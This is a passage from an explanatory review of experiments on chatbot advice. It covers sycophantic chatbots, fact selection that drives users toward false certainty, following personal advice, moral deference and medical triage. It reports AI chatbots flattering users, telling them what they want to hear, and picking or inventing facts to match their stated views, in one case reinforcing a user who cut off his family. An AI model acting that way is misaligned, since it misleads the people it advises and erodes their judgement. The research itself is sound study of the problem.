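The stakes were small. In the investment task, participants decided how to invest $1,000, but the researchers divided the resulting value by 350, so the real payment was about $3. Someone with little to lose may change their mind easily or may not bother to think about the advice. The chats were also short, and the 25-cent bonus available for engaging with them may have made participants more attentive than ordinary users.

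Chatbots don't necessarily withhold bad news when larger sums are at stake. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, Powdthavee (2026) ran 3,360 advisory conversations with seven models about investments, some of them fraudulent. The models warned of fraud at least as often when the investor was already persuaded as when they were not. This shows that models can still give important warnings to enthusiastic users, but not that real investors would heed them.

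*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment with a larger prize. About 420 people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity. Those who first talked to GPT-5.5 gave £25.80 on average, those who talked to another participant gave £28.30, and those who had no advice gave £30.40. These differences were not statistically significant. The AI explicitly or implicitly affirmed what people planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Participants noticed that the AI was more agreeable, but they also trusted it more.

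The AI's advice may still have influenced donations. The margin of error allows for a drop of as much as £10 compared with no advice. More importantly, Maier and colleagues compared average donations, and the average can stay the same if generous people give less and reluctant people give more. They recorded initial preferences only for people who received advice, so they can't tell whether donations would have converged in the same way without it.

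Their study also raises a difficulty for the idea of subtracting the slant from a chatbot's advice. When the researchers asked the AI to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it advised participants, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. The model of slanted advice assumes that the chatbot has a view of its own that users can recover. If that view changes this much with the conversation, it isn't clear what would remain after a user removed the slant.

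Few of the economic tasks involved identity or relationships, either. Eight of the 30 raised moral or social questions, such as how much to give a stranger or whether to be honest with a client, but none concerned someone the participant knew. On these eight, the baseline chatbot produced an estimated convergence of 0.07 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.14. That is consistent with the average for all tasks, but also with no effect or slight divergence. Conlon and Schwardmann themselves say that politics and personal conflict may be different.

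Finally, convergence does not prove better judgement where tastes differ. In the dictator game, one person may want to help a stranger and another may need the $3. A chatbot that advised everyone to send half would produce strong convergence without giving anyone new information. The suggestion to contribute 40–50% to the shared fund was a similar compromise, though it came with a useful calculation. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that current AI advice tends to improve judgement, but their evidence comes mainly from the seven tasks with a correct answer, where the improvement was small. For the other 23, they show that an ordinary chatbot did not push people towards more extreme versions of what they already favoured. This is a narrower claim, but it still contradicts what most of the experts expected.

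## Finding a hidden rule and judging political questions

In the experiment on economic decisions, the ordinary chatbot favoured the user's side but usually also gave some reasons against it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* examines a more one-sided adviser, whose examples all fit what the user already thinks. Batista and Griffiths tested people on a puzzle with a known answer. Those who used an unmodified chatbot solved it least often but became more confident.

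### A guess that is too narrow

The puzzle comes from a 1960 study by the psychologist Peter Wason. He showed people the numbers 2-4-6, told them that the numbers followed a rule, and let them propose other sets of three to find it. After each set, he said whether it followed the rule. Many people guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and tested sets such as 8-10-12. Wason's rule was only that the numbers had to increase, so people could keep testing sets like this, hear yes every time, and still have the wrong rule.

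Sets like these can't expose the error, because any set that fits the guess also fits the rule and gets a yes. The set 1-2-3 fits the rule but not the guess, so a yes to it shows that the guess was too narrow.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) explains that examples that fit a guess can expose the error if the guess is too broad. Someone who guesses "any three numbers" and proposes 6-4-2 will be told no. Looking for examples that fit a guess is therefore not always a sign of bias. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) reports that later researchers made this point about Wason's study. The strategy works badly in this puzzle, however, and the people who more often tested sets that contradicted their guess found the rule sooner and more often.

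Batista and Griffiths changed the rule so that all three numbers had to be even, and had a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supply the sets instead of letting people propose their own. "Going up by two" is still too narrow a guess. A person who holds this guess learns nothing if the chatbot offers 8-10-12, but 2-8-14 shows them that they are wrong.

### Five chatbots and one rule

The 557 participants each used one of five versions of the chatbot. Everyone first saw 2-4-6, wrote down a guess at the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The chatbot then supplied only two more sets, one at a time, and people guessed and rated again after each. The table shows how many of those who gave a final guess had found the rule, and how their confidence changed between the first round and the last.

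| Version | Instructions to the chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming | Offer sets that fit both the person's guess and the rule | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Disconfirming | Offer sets that break the guess but fit the rule | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Random | Offer sets from a prepared list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Unmodified | Run the game, with no guidance on choosing sets | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
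| Agreeable | Praise the person's thinking, with no guidance on choosing sets | 11.8% | At most +9.5 points |

People who saw random sets found the rule five times as often as those who used the unmodified chatbot. The gap was about 24 percentage points, with a margin of error running from 13 to 34. The other differences in discovery are much less certain. Batista and Griffiths had predicted that confirming sets would lead to fewer discoveries than disconfirming ones, but the difference they found could be due to chance.

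Random sets worked better than sets chosen to contradict the guess, possibly because they ruled out more wrong rules at once. A contradicting set such as 2-8-14 disproves "going up by two" but still rises in equal steps, so it can lead to another guess that is too narrow. A random set such as 40-6-18 disproves both rising order and equal steps. With only two new sets, that could make a large difference.

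The confidence results are clearer and show poor calibration. Average confidence in the random group fell by 57 points, so it must have started at 57 or higher and finished at 43 or lower. In that group, 30% of people were right. The other groups probably started at about the same level, since everyone made their first guess from the same three numbers. If so, people who used the unmodified chatbot finished at 62 or higher on average, though only 6% of them were right.

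About 16% of the random group never gave a final rating, the highest dropout rate of any group, compared with 2% of the confirming group. The people who dropped out may have been those least likely to find the rule, but even if all of them had failed, roughly a quarter of the random group would have found it.

A more serious limitation is that no participants tested sets of their own. Wason's participants, who had no chatbot, mostly chose sets that fit their guesses, so people working alone might have done no better than those who used the unmodified chatbot. The experiment shows that this chatbot was much worse than a source of random examples. Such sources are rare in ordinary life, because someone has to know the rule to produce the examples. The nearest equivalent may be an adviser who decides which facts matter before hearing what the user thinks.

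### Becoming surer without learning anything

Batista and Griffiths can explain the rise in confidence without assuming that people are vain or careless. They imagine someone who follows Bayes' rule, the formula for how far evidence should change a belief. For each possible explanation, the person multiplies how likely it seemed before by how likely the new evidence would be if it were true. The person then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

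Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that the rule is "even numbers going up by two" and a 40% chance that it is "any three even numbers", which is the actual rule. If the first rule is correct, every set will go up by two. If the second is correct, they expect one set in five to do so by chance. The chatbot now offers 8-10-12.

| Possible rule | Belief before | Chance of a set like this | Product | Belief after |
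|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going up by two | 60% | 100% | 0.60 | 88% |
| Any three even numbers | 40% | 20% | 0.08 | 12% |

After a second set of the same kind, they will be 97% sure of the wrong rule. The arithmetic is correct, but the 20% figure wrongly assumes that the chatbot picked the set at random. In fact, the chatbot chose 8-10-12 to match the guess, and would have done so whichever rule was true. The chance of seeing such a set was therefore 100% in both rows, and the person should have stayed at 60%.

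The paper also proves that a group of such people will, on average, get no closer to the truth. For example, 100 people might share the same 60–40 belief, with 60 telling the chatbot the narrow rule and 40 the broad one. The chatbot gives each of them a set drawn from the rule they named. All 60 see numbers going up by two, and so do 8 of the 40, by chance. These 68 people become 88% sure of the narrow rule, while the other 32 see a set that rules it out. The group's average belief in the narrow rule is still 60%, although everyone is now surer of one rule or the other. If the chatbot had drawn every set from the true rule, the average would have fallen to 18%.

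This result depends on people naming each rule in proportion to how strongly they believe it. If all 100 had named the rule they thought more likely, all of them would have ended up 88% sure of it, and the group would have moved away from the truth.

### How true facts can lead to a false belief

The person in this example has no idea that the chatbot is choosing examples to suit them. Chandra and colleagues wanted to know whether a warning would help. In their model, a user starts out undecided between two answers to a question, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. Each round has four steps:

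1. The user voices one of the two opinions. The more they believe it, the more likely they are to voice it.
2. The chatbot looks at two new facts that bear on the question.
3. It tells the user about one of them.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule.

In the simulations, vaccines are safe, but each fact has only a 60% chance of supporting that conclusion. One day's facts might be a study that found no link between vaccines and autism and a child's severe allergic reaction to a flu shot. An impartial chatbot reports one of the two at random. If the user has just voiced doubts, a sycophantic chatbot mentions the allergic reaction or invents a study that did find a link.

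Each worrying fact multiplies the user's odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5, and each reassuring fact divides them by 1.5. An undecided user who takes the replies at face value therefore needs to hear 12 more worrying facts than reassuring ones to become 99% sure of the false answer. With an impartial chatbot, the chance of this is under 1%. With a chatbot that always flatters and can invent facts, it happens to half of all users, because the chatbot keeps reinforcing whichever opinion they voice first.

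Forbidding a chatbot to invent facts helps, but it can still choose which true facts to present. An impartial chatbot presents a worrying fact about vaccines in 40% of rounds. Suppose another chatbot always picks whichever of two true facts suits the user. A user who voices doubts then hears a worrying fact in 64% of rounds, because at least one of the two is worrying that often. A user who voices confidence in vaccines hears one in only 16% of rounds, when both are worrying. For an undecided user, who voices each opinion half the time, the average is still 40%. But after a run of worrying facts, the user voices doubts more often and so hears still more of them. In the simulations, a chatbot limited to true facts led unsuspecting users into a confident false belief more often than an impartial one did, even when it selected facts to please them in only one reply in ten.

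A user who knows that a chatbot is selecting facts can discount the selection, as people may have done with the slant they expected in the economic experiment. But selection is harder to detect than invention. A chatbot that invents facts can agree with the user every time, while one that only selects true facts sometimes has none that support the user's view. The selecting chatbot supports a doubting user in 64% of rounds and a confident one in 84%, so it is easier to mistake for an impartial chatbot, which would be expected to support them in 40% and 60%. Wary users fell into false certainty much less often than unsuspecting ones. Even so, a chatbot limited to true facts was more dangerous to wary users than an impartial one if it selected facts to please them in at least a fifth of its replies.

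Chandra and colleagues compare this to a known result in economics. A prosecutor who strategically chooses what a judge learns can raise the conviction rate, even if the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing.

They regard their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist, but that is true only of someone who gets all their evidence from the chatbot and keeps talking to it. A real person can ask a doctor or lose interest. Some people come close to the model's assumption, though. One accountant became convinced he was trapped in a false universe and cut ties with his family on a chatbot's advice, which left him fewer people to tell him otherwise. He later suspected the chatbot of flattering him but went on believing it.

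### Conversations about gun control and abortion

Questions about gun control have no correct answer, but researchers can measure whether a conversation strengthens people's opinions. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) did this in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were, talked briefly to one of four versions of a chatbot running on GPT-4o, and gave the ratings again. The researchers had told one version to affirm people's views and another to question them. A third had no special instructions, and a fourth, the comparison condition, talked about owning dogs and cats.

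The second experiment repeated this with GPT-5 and 1,019 people, who discussed abortion, immigration or universal healthcare.

Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that people who talked to the agreeing chatbot became 2.68 percentage points more extreme than those who talked about pets, while those who talked to the disagreeing one became 2.28 points less extreme. The agreeing chatbot also raised certainty by 4.04 points. These changes are small, but the comparison with the pets group shows that each chatbot accounted for roughly half of the 5-point gap in extremity between the agreeing and disagreeing groups.

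The standard GPT-4o did not make opinions significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to. The effect of deliberate agreement was under 3 points, so a standard model could have had half that effect without the experiment detecting it. Even so, the result may differ from the number puzzle's because an unmodified chatbot tends to set out both sides of a famous controversy but not to offer alternatives when someone guesses a rule about even numbers.

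The agreeing chatbots also made people more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Ibrahim and colleagues found no such effect after three weeks, compared with a neutral chatbot, so the boost to self-image may be short-lived. People also thought the agreeing chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeing ones highly biased, although both had instructions to take a side.

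### When information works as endorsement

A chatbot that agrees with someone about immigration usually tells them they are right and gives them facts that support their view. Rathje and colleagues separated these behaviours in their third experiment, in which 1,183 people talked to versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini that either affirmed or challenged their opinions, and either supplied facts or did not.

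People who heard agreement from the chatbots ended up with more extreme opinions than people who heard disagreement, but only when the chatbots supplied facts. Affirmation made the conversation more enjoyable, but it was mostly the facts that changed people's opinions.

Two other experiments provide less direct evidence for the same conclusion. In the number puzzle, people whose chatbot praised their thinking were no less likely to find the rule than people who used the unmodified chatbot. In the economic experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, one-sided considerations predicted people's choices better than flattery did.

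Informational support can therefore have the effect of endorsement even if the chatbot never says that the user is right. Suppose the person whose sister forgot their birthday asks whether to block her, and the chatbot replies: "Blocking a number takes a few seconds. Many adults have little contact with a brother or sister. Some people feel relieved after cutting off a relative who let them down." Every sentence may be true, and none gives a verdict. But all three make blocking her seem reasonable, and the reply leaves out any reason not to, such as that some people regret a break like this and find it hard to undo. Someone checking the reply for flattery or false statements would find nothing wrong with it.

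A better check is to ask the same question from the opposite position and compare the facts in the two replies. If someone who wants to forgive the sister gets a completely different list, the chatbot is choosing its facts to suit the user.

The results don't mean that endorsement without facts is harmless. A political opinion held for years may be hard to change by saying "good point", but a person who has just hurt a relative and isn't sure whether to apologise may be much easier to reassure.

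Chatbots also vary in how selective they are about the information they offer. The confirming chatbot in the number puzzle had instructions to offer nothing that conflicted with the user's guess. The baseline chatbot in the economic experiment was less one-sided, and people still made slightly smaller errors with it than without a chatbot.

### Political facts, and what standard chatbots select

Opinions can become stronger without becoming less accurate. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked people in the UK to rate their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19, before and after researching two of these topics. In the first trial, 1,147 people used either a chatbot or an internet search. Both groups came to believe true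 statements slightly more and false ones slightly less, and the researchers found no difference between the groups.

In a second study with 1,711 people, some used a version of GPT-4o instructed to support whatever they already believed. Others used the standard model or a version that argued for a randomly chosen side. The special instructions did not detectably change which statements people believed. The margin of error was wider than the range Luettgau and colleagues had set in advance as negligible, so a small effect in either direction remains possible.

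This study and that of Rathje and colleagues measured different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Someone who hears only the facts that favour their side can become more extreme without believing anything false. Luettgau and colleagues did measure extremism, but they counted only people who crossed from one side of an issue to the other, so they would have missed someone who went from mild to fierce support for immigration controls.

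Standard chatbots may also be more selective with some users than with others. *AI Pandering*, an audit, used AI models to simulate people with various political outlooks talking to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. Although the simulated users never stated their ideology, the chatbots inferred it, expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts depending on the user, and recommended different news sources. They moved towards the user's initial viewpoint in 60–90% of conversations, and most strongly when the user's views were extreme. An average effect near zero, like that of the standard GPT-4o on gun control, could therefore hide a larger effect on people with extreme views. The audit can't confirm this because no real people took part.

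Chatbots that remember their users have more information for tailoring answers to them. Researchers at Penn State found that models mirrored a user's politics more when they could accurately infer those views from the conversation, and that a short stored profile of the user increased agreeableness most. Rathje's participants had one brief conversation each, so the standard chatbot had little information about what they wanted to hear.

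Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) reports a more hopeful view from the data editor of the Financial Times, who argues that chatbots tend to move people towards mainstream consensus and expert judgement. Whether that is an improvement depends on what people would otherwise have read. Of the studies described here, only the one by Luettgau and colleagues compared chatbots with a common alternative, a search engine. The chatbots did about as well and took slightly less time.

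## Personal advice that people followed: a British trial

Some of the researchers who compared chatbots with a search engine also tested personal advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Weeks later, most people who had discussed a problem of their own said they had followed the advice. Their well-being was no better than that of people who had chatted about their hobbies.

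### Eight ways of giving advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the trial in July 2025 with a sample that broadly matched the British population. Participants chose to talk about health, careers or relationships, which were also the most common subjects in Anthropic's study of requests for guidance. To help them settle on one issue, they then answered 16 questions, such as "Are you overdue for promotion?" or "Do you often feel lonely or excluded?"

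A computer randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups. Eight groups talked to a chatbot about their issue. The chatbot's instructions varied in three ways, and each of these groups had a different combination.

| What varied | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A brief instruction to keep the user safe | A long list, including giving only evidence-based advice, checking for risks and referring people to experts |
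| Actionability | Any kind of advice, in the manner of a good friend | Specific steps, in the manner of a skilled counsellor, therapist or doctor |
| Personalisation | Only the issue the person had chosen | Also their age and other background details, their answers to the other questions and their well-being scores |

Two of these comparisons changed more than one thing at once. The actionability instructions changed the chatbot's role from friend to professional as well as the kind of advice it gave. The long safety list also told the chatbot to summarise what the user had said and ask whether it had understood correctly, much as Carl Rogers recommended. The trial can't show what that instruction did on its own.

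The ninth group, the comparison condition, discussed a hobby or interest with a chatbot that had no special instructions. About four in ten of that chatbot's messages still contained a suggestion, compared with about nine in ten in the other groups. Roughly 95% of all participants returned for the follow-up survey two to three weeks later.

### How many people said they had followed the advice

At the follow-up, 75.6% of people in the eight advice groups said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. The difference is 16 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Part of it may come from the number of suggestions people heard, because someone who hears twice as many is more likely to find one worth trying.

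Of the three instructions, only personalisation reliably made a difference. It raised the share of people who reported following the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, although the margin of error includes effects close to zero. By topic, the rates were 73.0% for health, 70.5% for relationships and 64.8% for careers. All three are below the overall rate of 75.6%, and the paper doesn't explain why, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

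People with moderately serious problems were the most likely to report following the advice. Those who rated their own problems as very severe were the least likely, but 62% of them still reported following it. Luettgau and colleagues also had an AI model rate the stakes of the advice, based on how much following it would change the person's life, how hard it would be to undo and how long it would take. More than 60% of people reported following advice with high or very high stakes, and the researchers found no reliable link between the stakes and whether people followed the advice.

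The researchers conclude that people don't rely on AI any less when more is at stake, and that developers therefore need to build in safeguards. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, though the safeguards may still be wise. The AI model rated only the most important piece of advice in each conversation, while participants reported whether they had followed the advice in general. Someone advised to change careers and go to bed earlier could say they had followed the advice after a few early nights. Most participants also discussed fairly minor issues. Even if people do follow high-stakes advice just as readily, that is a mistake only when the advice is bad.

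### Flattery, rated quality and following

Right after the conversation, participants rated how concrete, safe, surprising and valuable the advice was, and how strongly they intended to follow it. Intention best predicted whether they later said they had followed the advice, and each extra point on the intention scale was associated with nearly double the odds. People were also somewhat more likely to follow advice that had surprised them. Their ratings of its concreteness, safety and value did not detectably predict whether they followed it.

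Quality may still have influenced whether people followed the advice. The researchers entered all the ratings into one analysis, so the result for quality is a comparison among people with the same intention to follow the advice. If someone intends to follow advice because it seems valuable, the analysis counts that influence under intention, and the value rating adds little to the prediction.

Another AI model scored the chatbot's messages for five kinds of sycophancy. The overall score did not reliably predict whether people followed the advice. When the researchers analysed each kind separately, they found that people were more likely to follow advice from a chatbot that had flattered them or shown "validation seeking". The term here means trying to win the user's approval, not emotional validation or endorsement. The paper reports no such link for excessive agreement, the kind closest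 to endorsement.

The researchers had not planned this breakdown, and they didn't vary flattery at random. Participants who were already enthusiastic might have drawn more praise from the chatbot and also have been more likely to act. The result is worth testing in an experiment, but it isn't yet a reason to think that flattery makes people follow advice.

### Well-being after the conversation

Luettgau and colleagues asked people 90 questions about mood, sleep, physical symptoms, work and social life before the conversation, straight after it and at the follow-up. They combined the answers into a single well-being score. The table shows the differences between groups in how much their scores had changed since the start. One unit is roughly a standard deviation, so all the differences are small.

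| Comparison | Straight after | Two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice compared with hobbies | 0.09 lower | 0.02 lower (not reliable) |
| Personalised advice compared with hobbies | 0.07 lower | No difference |
| Followed the advice compared with didn't, personal advice | 0.05 higher | 0.11 higher |
| Followed the advice compared with didn't, hobbies | 0.13 higher | 0.17 higher |

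According to the paper's abstract, personal advice "temporarily reduced well-being". That reduction is relative to the hobby group, whose mood the conversation had lifted, so it doesn't show that people would have felt better if they had never raised their problem. It is also unsurprising that people feel less cheerful after talking for 20 minutes about a stalled career than about gardening.

By the follow-up, the difference had almost disappeared. People with a personalised chatbot were doing slightly better than those with a non-personalised one (by 0.05), but no better than people who had talked about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues also checked for harm to individuals that the averages might not show. About 6–8% of people in each group had noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety than at the start, with similar rates for those who had discussed a problem and those who had discussed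 a hobby.

People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but this may not be because the advice worked. They were already ahead straight after the conversation, before they could have followed anything, and the gap was at least as large in the hobby group. People who are ready to make changes, or who tend to give positive answers in surveys, may be more likely to report both following advice and greater well-being.

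### What a comparison with hobbies can show

In the trial, talking to a chatbot about a problem was no better for well-being than talking to one about a hobby. The paper's title, which continues "but it does not improve their well-being", makes a broader claim than this result supports. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the trial cannot show how they would have fared without one.

The two kinds of conversation may both have helped, both done harm, or both had no effect. Luettgau and colleagues report that well-being returned roughly to its starting level. A large lasting effect of either kind is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

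An advantage of comparing two conversations is that the hobby group accounts for the improvement many people feel after any friendly chat. The estimate is also fairly precise, since the margin of error excludes an extra benefit from personal advice of more than about 0.04.

But a broad measure of well-being is an imprecise way to judge advice. Someone might learn how to ask for a pay rise, get it, and answer 90 questions about sleep, pain and friendship much as before. Good advice can also make people feel worse for a while, such as when it leads them to apologise to a sister or see a doctor about a symptom they had been ignoring. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether people made better decisions.

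### Did people follow the advice because it fitted them?

The effect of personalisation in the British trial suggests that people are more willing to act on advice that suits their circumstances. A chatbot told that someone works nights, for example, won't suggest an evening class. Even the non-personalised chatbots were told which problem the person had chosen, so the trial tested only the value of additional background. But in Kelley and Riedl's tests, personal details also made models more comforting, so people in the British trial may have responded to that change in manner rather than to more suitable advice.

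*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind study published in September, found the opposite at first. In the study, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers set the topics, such as personal boundaries or how people show affection. One version of the chatbot had no information about the user, one had summaries of the earlier conversations, and one had a profile based on a long survey the user had filled in beforehand.

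After the first conversation, people with either personalised version said they were less willing to take its advice than people with the ordinary one. The gap was 0.35 standard deviations for the version with memory and 0.41 for the version with a profile. These figures are larger than conventional effect sizes would be, because the calculation leaves out stable differences between people. Willingness to take advice then rose in all three groups, and fastest in the profile group, which closed about half of its initial gap by the fifth day.

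Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon may feel intrusive, but their first-day results give a reason to doubt this. The version with memory had no earlier conversations to summarise that day, so it had no more information about users than the ordinary version. Yet people were almost as reluctant to take its advice as that of the version with a profile. Both personalised versions had instructions on how to tailor their replies, and the researchers acknowledge in a footnote that these instructions may explain the difference from the ordinary version.

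Personalisation had no detectable effect on how friendly, kind and pleasant people found the chatbot, or on their self-efficacy, meaning their confidence that they can handle what comes up in their lives. People did notice the personalisation, and rated both personalised versions as much more tailored to them than the ordinary one. Familiarity seemed to matter more, since people in all three groups found the chatbot more useful and competent, and felt closer to it, as the week went on.

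The two studies can't establish whether people follow advice because it fits them well. British participants brought a problem of their own and reported weeks later what they had done, while Akbulut's participants discussed topics they had not chosen and said the same day how willing they were to take advice. Background details are probably more useful when someone has a real problem to solve. Neither study measured whether the personalised advice suited the person better. That would require someone who knew the person's circumstances to compare it with the non-personalised advice.

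### Did they follow it because it was sound?

The advice in the British trial was rarely dangerous. An AI model that the researchers had trained on experts' ratings checked every message and had the chatbot rewrite any that looked harmful. A later inspection found that only 0.09% of messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. However, it is hard to decide what counts as harmful, as the experts who rated the training examples showed only slight to fair agreement with each other.

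In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked AI models' replies to questions about well-being above top-voted Reddit comments, both overall and for effectiveness and warmth. The paper also reports that GPT-4o, the model used in the British trial, did better than the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. So the advice that British participants followed may well have been decent, but that doesn't show that they followed it because it was decent.

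Researchers have to vary the quality of advice to find out whether people respond to it. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) did this with everyday moral dilemmas in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. People answered on a 100-point scale from the selfish choice to the unselfish one.

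In one experiment, 490 people answered a dilemma and then tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI, which gave half of them sensible advice and the other half nonsense. For example, when asked about teammates who don't do their share of the work, the nonsensical version recommended daily interpretive dance and three varieties of potted plant. Everyone then received a well-argued recommendation on the dilemma and answered it again. When the recommendation was selfish, it moved people about 18 points towards the selfish choice in both groups. People who had been given nonsense noticed it and trusted the chatbot less, but this had no detectable effect on how far they followed its recommendation.

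The next experiment varied the reasons given for the advice. All 663 participants used the sensible chatbot, which then recommended the selfish choice. Some read good reasons for it, such as what the extra $100 could pay for. Others read only the recommendation and a restatement of the dilemma. A third group read absurd reasons, such as that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated at the lower price, or that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the sale.

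| Reasons given for the selfish choice | Average change in people's answers |
|---|---|
| Good reasons | About 10 points towards it |
| No reasons | 7 points towards it |
| Absurd reasons | 7 points away from it |

Absurd reasons backfired, but good reasons were not reliably more persuasive than none. Landes and colleagues infer that people mostly defer to a chatbot's recommendation as long as nothing in it is obviously wrong. This worries them because someone who adopts a moral view without weighing the reasons doesn't learn to judge such cases for themselves.

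Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, found the same with a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save others. People were no more likely to follow advice that came with an argument than advice that didn't, whether they thought it came from a chatbot or a human adviser. The published version, *Justification optional*, reports 1,269 participants. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people accept the advice because it offers an easy way out of a hard choice.

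A more charitable explanation for the laptop result is that people may have weighed the reasons even when the chatbot gave none. The restated dilemma still mentioned the $200 and the $300, so the appeal of an extra $100 was obvious, and the good reasons told people little they couldn't have worked out for themselves. Reasons could matter much more when they contain new information, as in the political conversations, where mainly the facts changed people's opinions. The experiment could also have missed a modest advantage for good reasons, such as the 3 points in the table.

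The moral experiments suggest that people in the British trial would have rejected absurd advice but might have followed mediocre advice almost as often as good advice. This is only an inference, because moving a slider on a screen is much easier than having a difficult conversation with a manager.

### Or because they already meant to do it?

People can truthfully report that they followed a chatbot's advice even if they would have done the same thing without it. For example, someone who has bought running shoes might tell the chatbot that they want to get fit, receive the suggestion to run three times a week, and be running three weeks later, as they would have been anyway. A chatbot that endorses people's plans, as the AI usually did in the lottery experiment by Maier and colleagues, will produce many such cases.

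Luettgau and colleagues asked about intentions only after the conversation, so they can't identify the people who already planned to do what the chatbot advised. Results from the hobby group suggest that such cases are common. Nearly 60% of its members said they had followed advice, and people who enjoy a hobby probably do much of what a chatbot would suggest anyway. However, people were more likely to follow advice that surprised them, and a suggestion to do what they already had in mind should not have surprised them. But the link was weak, and advice can support a decision someone has already made while still being surprising in its details.

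Self-reports have other weaknesses. People forget what a chatbot said three weeks ago, and some who didn't follow the advice will say they did because they think the researchers hope so. "Following" can also mean anything from a single attempt to a lasting change.

Asking people whether the advice made a difference doesn't solve the problem. Landes and colleagues asked participants whether they would have given the same answer regardless of the chatbot's recommendation. Agreement was about the same in all three groups, although the advice had pushed one group in the opposite direction from the other two. Comparing people's answers before and after the advice was far more informative.

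A trial of personal advice could similarly ask people to write down what they plan to do before they talk to the chatbot. It would also need a group who describe their problem but get no advice. If 76 in 100 people say they followed advice to speak to their manager, but 60 in 100 with the same problem do so without a chatbot, the advice changed the behaviour of about 16 in 100. The hobby group's 59.5% can't replace that second figure, because its members were reporting on advice about something else.

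## Medical choices and common biases: when the information is there

The British trial of personal advice could not separate good decisions from bad ones, because nobody can say for certain whether a particular person should change jobs. Medical choices are easier to judge, since doctors can usually say whether a set of symptoms calls for an ambulance. In such cases the adviser's job is mainly informational support, and researchers can check whether the information reached people and improved their choices.

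### Ten medical scenarios

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, had 1,298 UK adults imagine being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right action for each from five options, ranging from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants chose an action and named the conditions they had considered.

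The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The fourth, the comparison group, used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows the results, including the 47% that heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* gives for the comparison group.

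| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People without a chatbot | 47% | About 43% |

People with a chatbot were therefore worse at naming a relevant condition than people who looked things up elsewhere, and no better at deciding what to do. Both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. In the University of Oxford's summary of the trial, Rebecca Payne, a GP and one of the researchers, warns that asking a chatbot about symptoms "can be dangerous". Some of the chatbots' answers were dangerously wrong, but on average their users did not choose worse actions than the other group.

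The gap between the models alone and the people using them is much larger for identifying conditions than for choosing actions. Even if every participant had given the model every fact and followed its recommendation, only about 56% would have chosen the right action.

### Where the information was lost

Information was lost at two points in the conversations. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of conversations, compared with about 95% of cases when they had the full scenario, so they did not always receive all the facts. Fewer than 35% of participants then named a relevant condition in their final answer, so many did not use what the model had told them.

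To study the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out facts that the model needed. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. In the other nine, the model gave its advice without the missing facts.

One scenario described a brain haemorrhage, with a sudden, severe headache and a stiff neck. Two people sent the chatbot similar messages about it, and it told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model. But the statistics blog StatsChat (2026) points out that the first person had stressed how suddenly the headache came on, while the second had not mentioned it. Sudden onset helps distinguish a haemorrhage from a migraine, so the model had some reason to answer differently, but it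 should have asked the second person how quickly the headache began.

A chatbot may therefore need to gather facts to understand a patient's situation accurately. Patients often don't know which of their symptoms matter, so a chatbot could paraphrase the second headache message perfectly and still not understand the situation.

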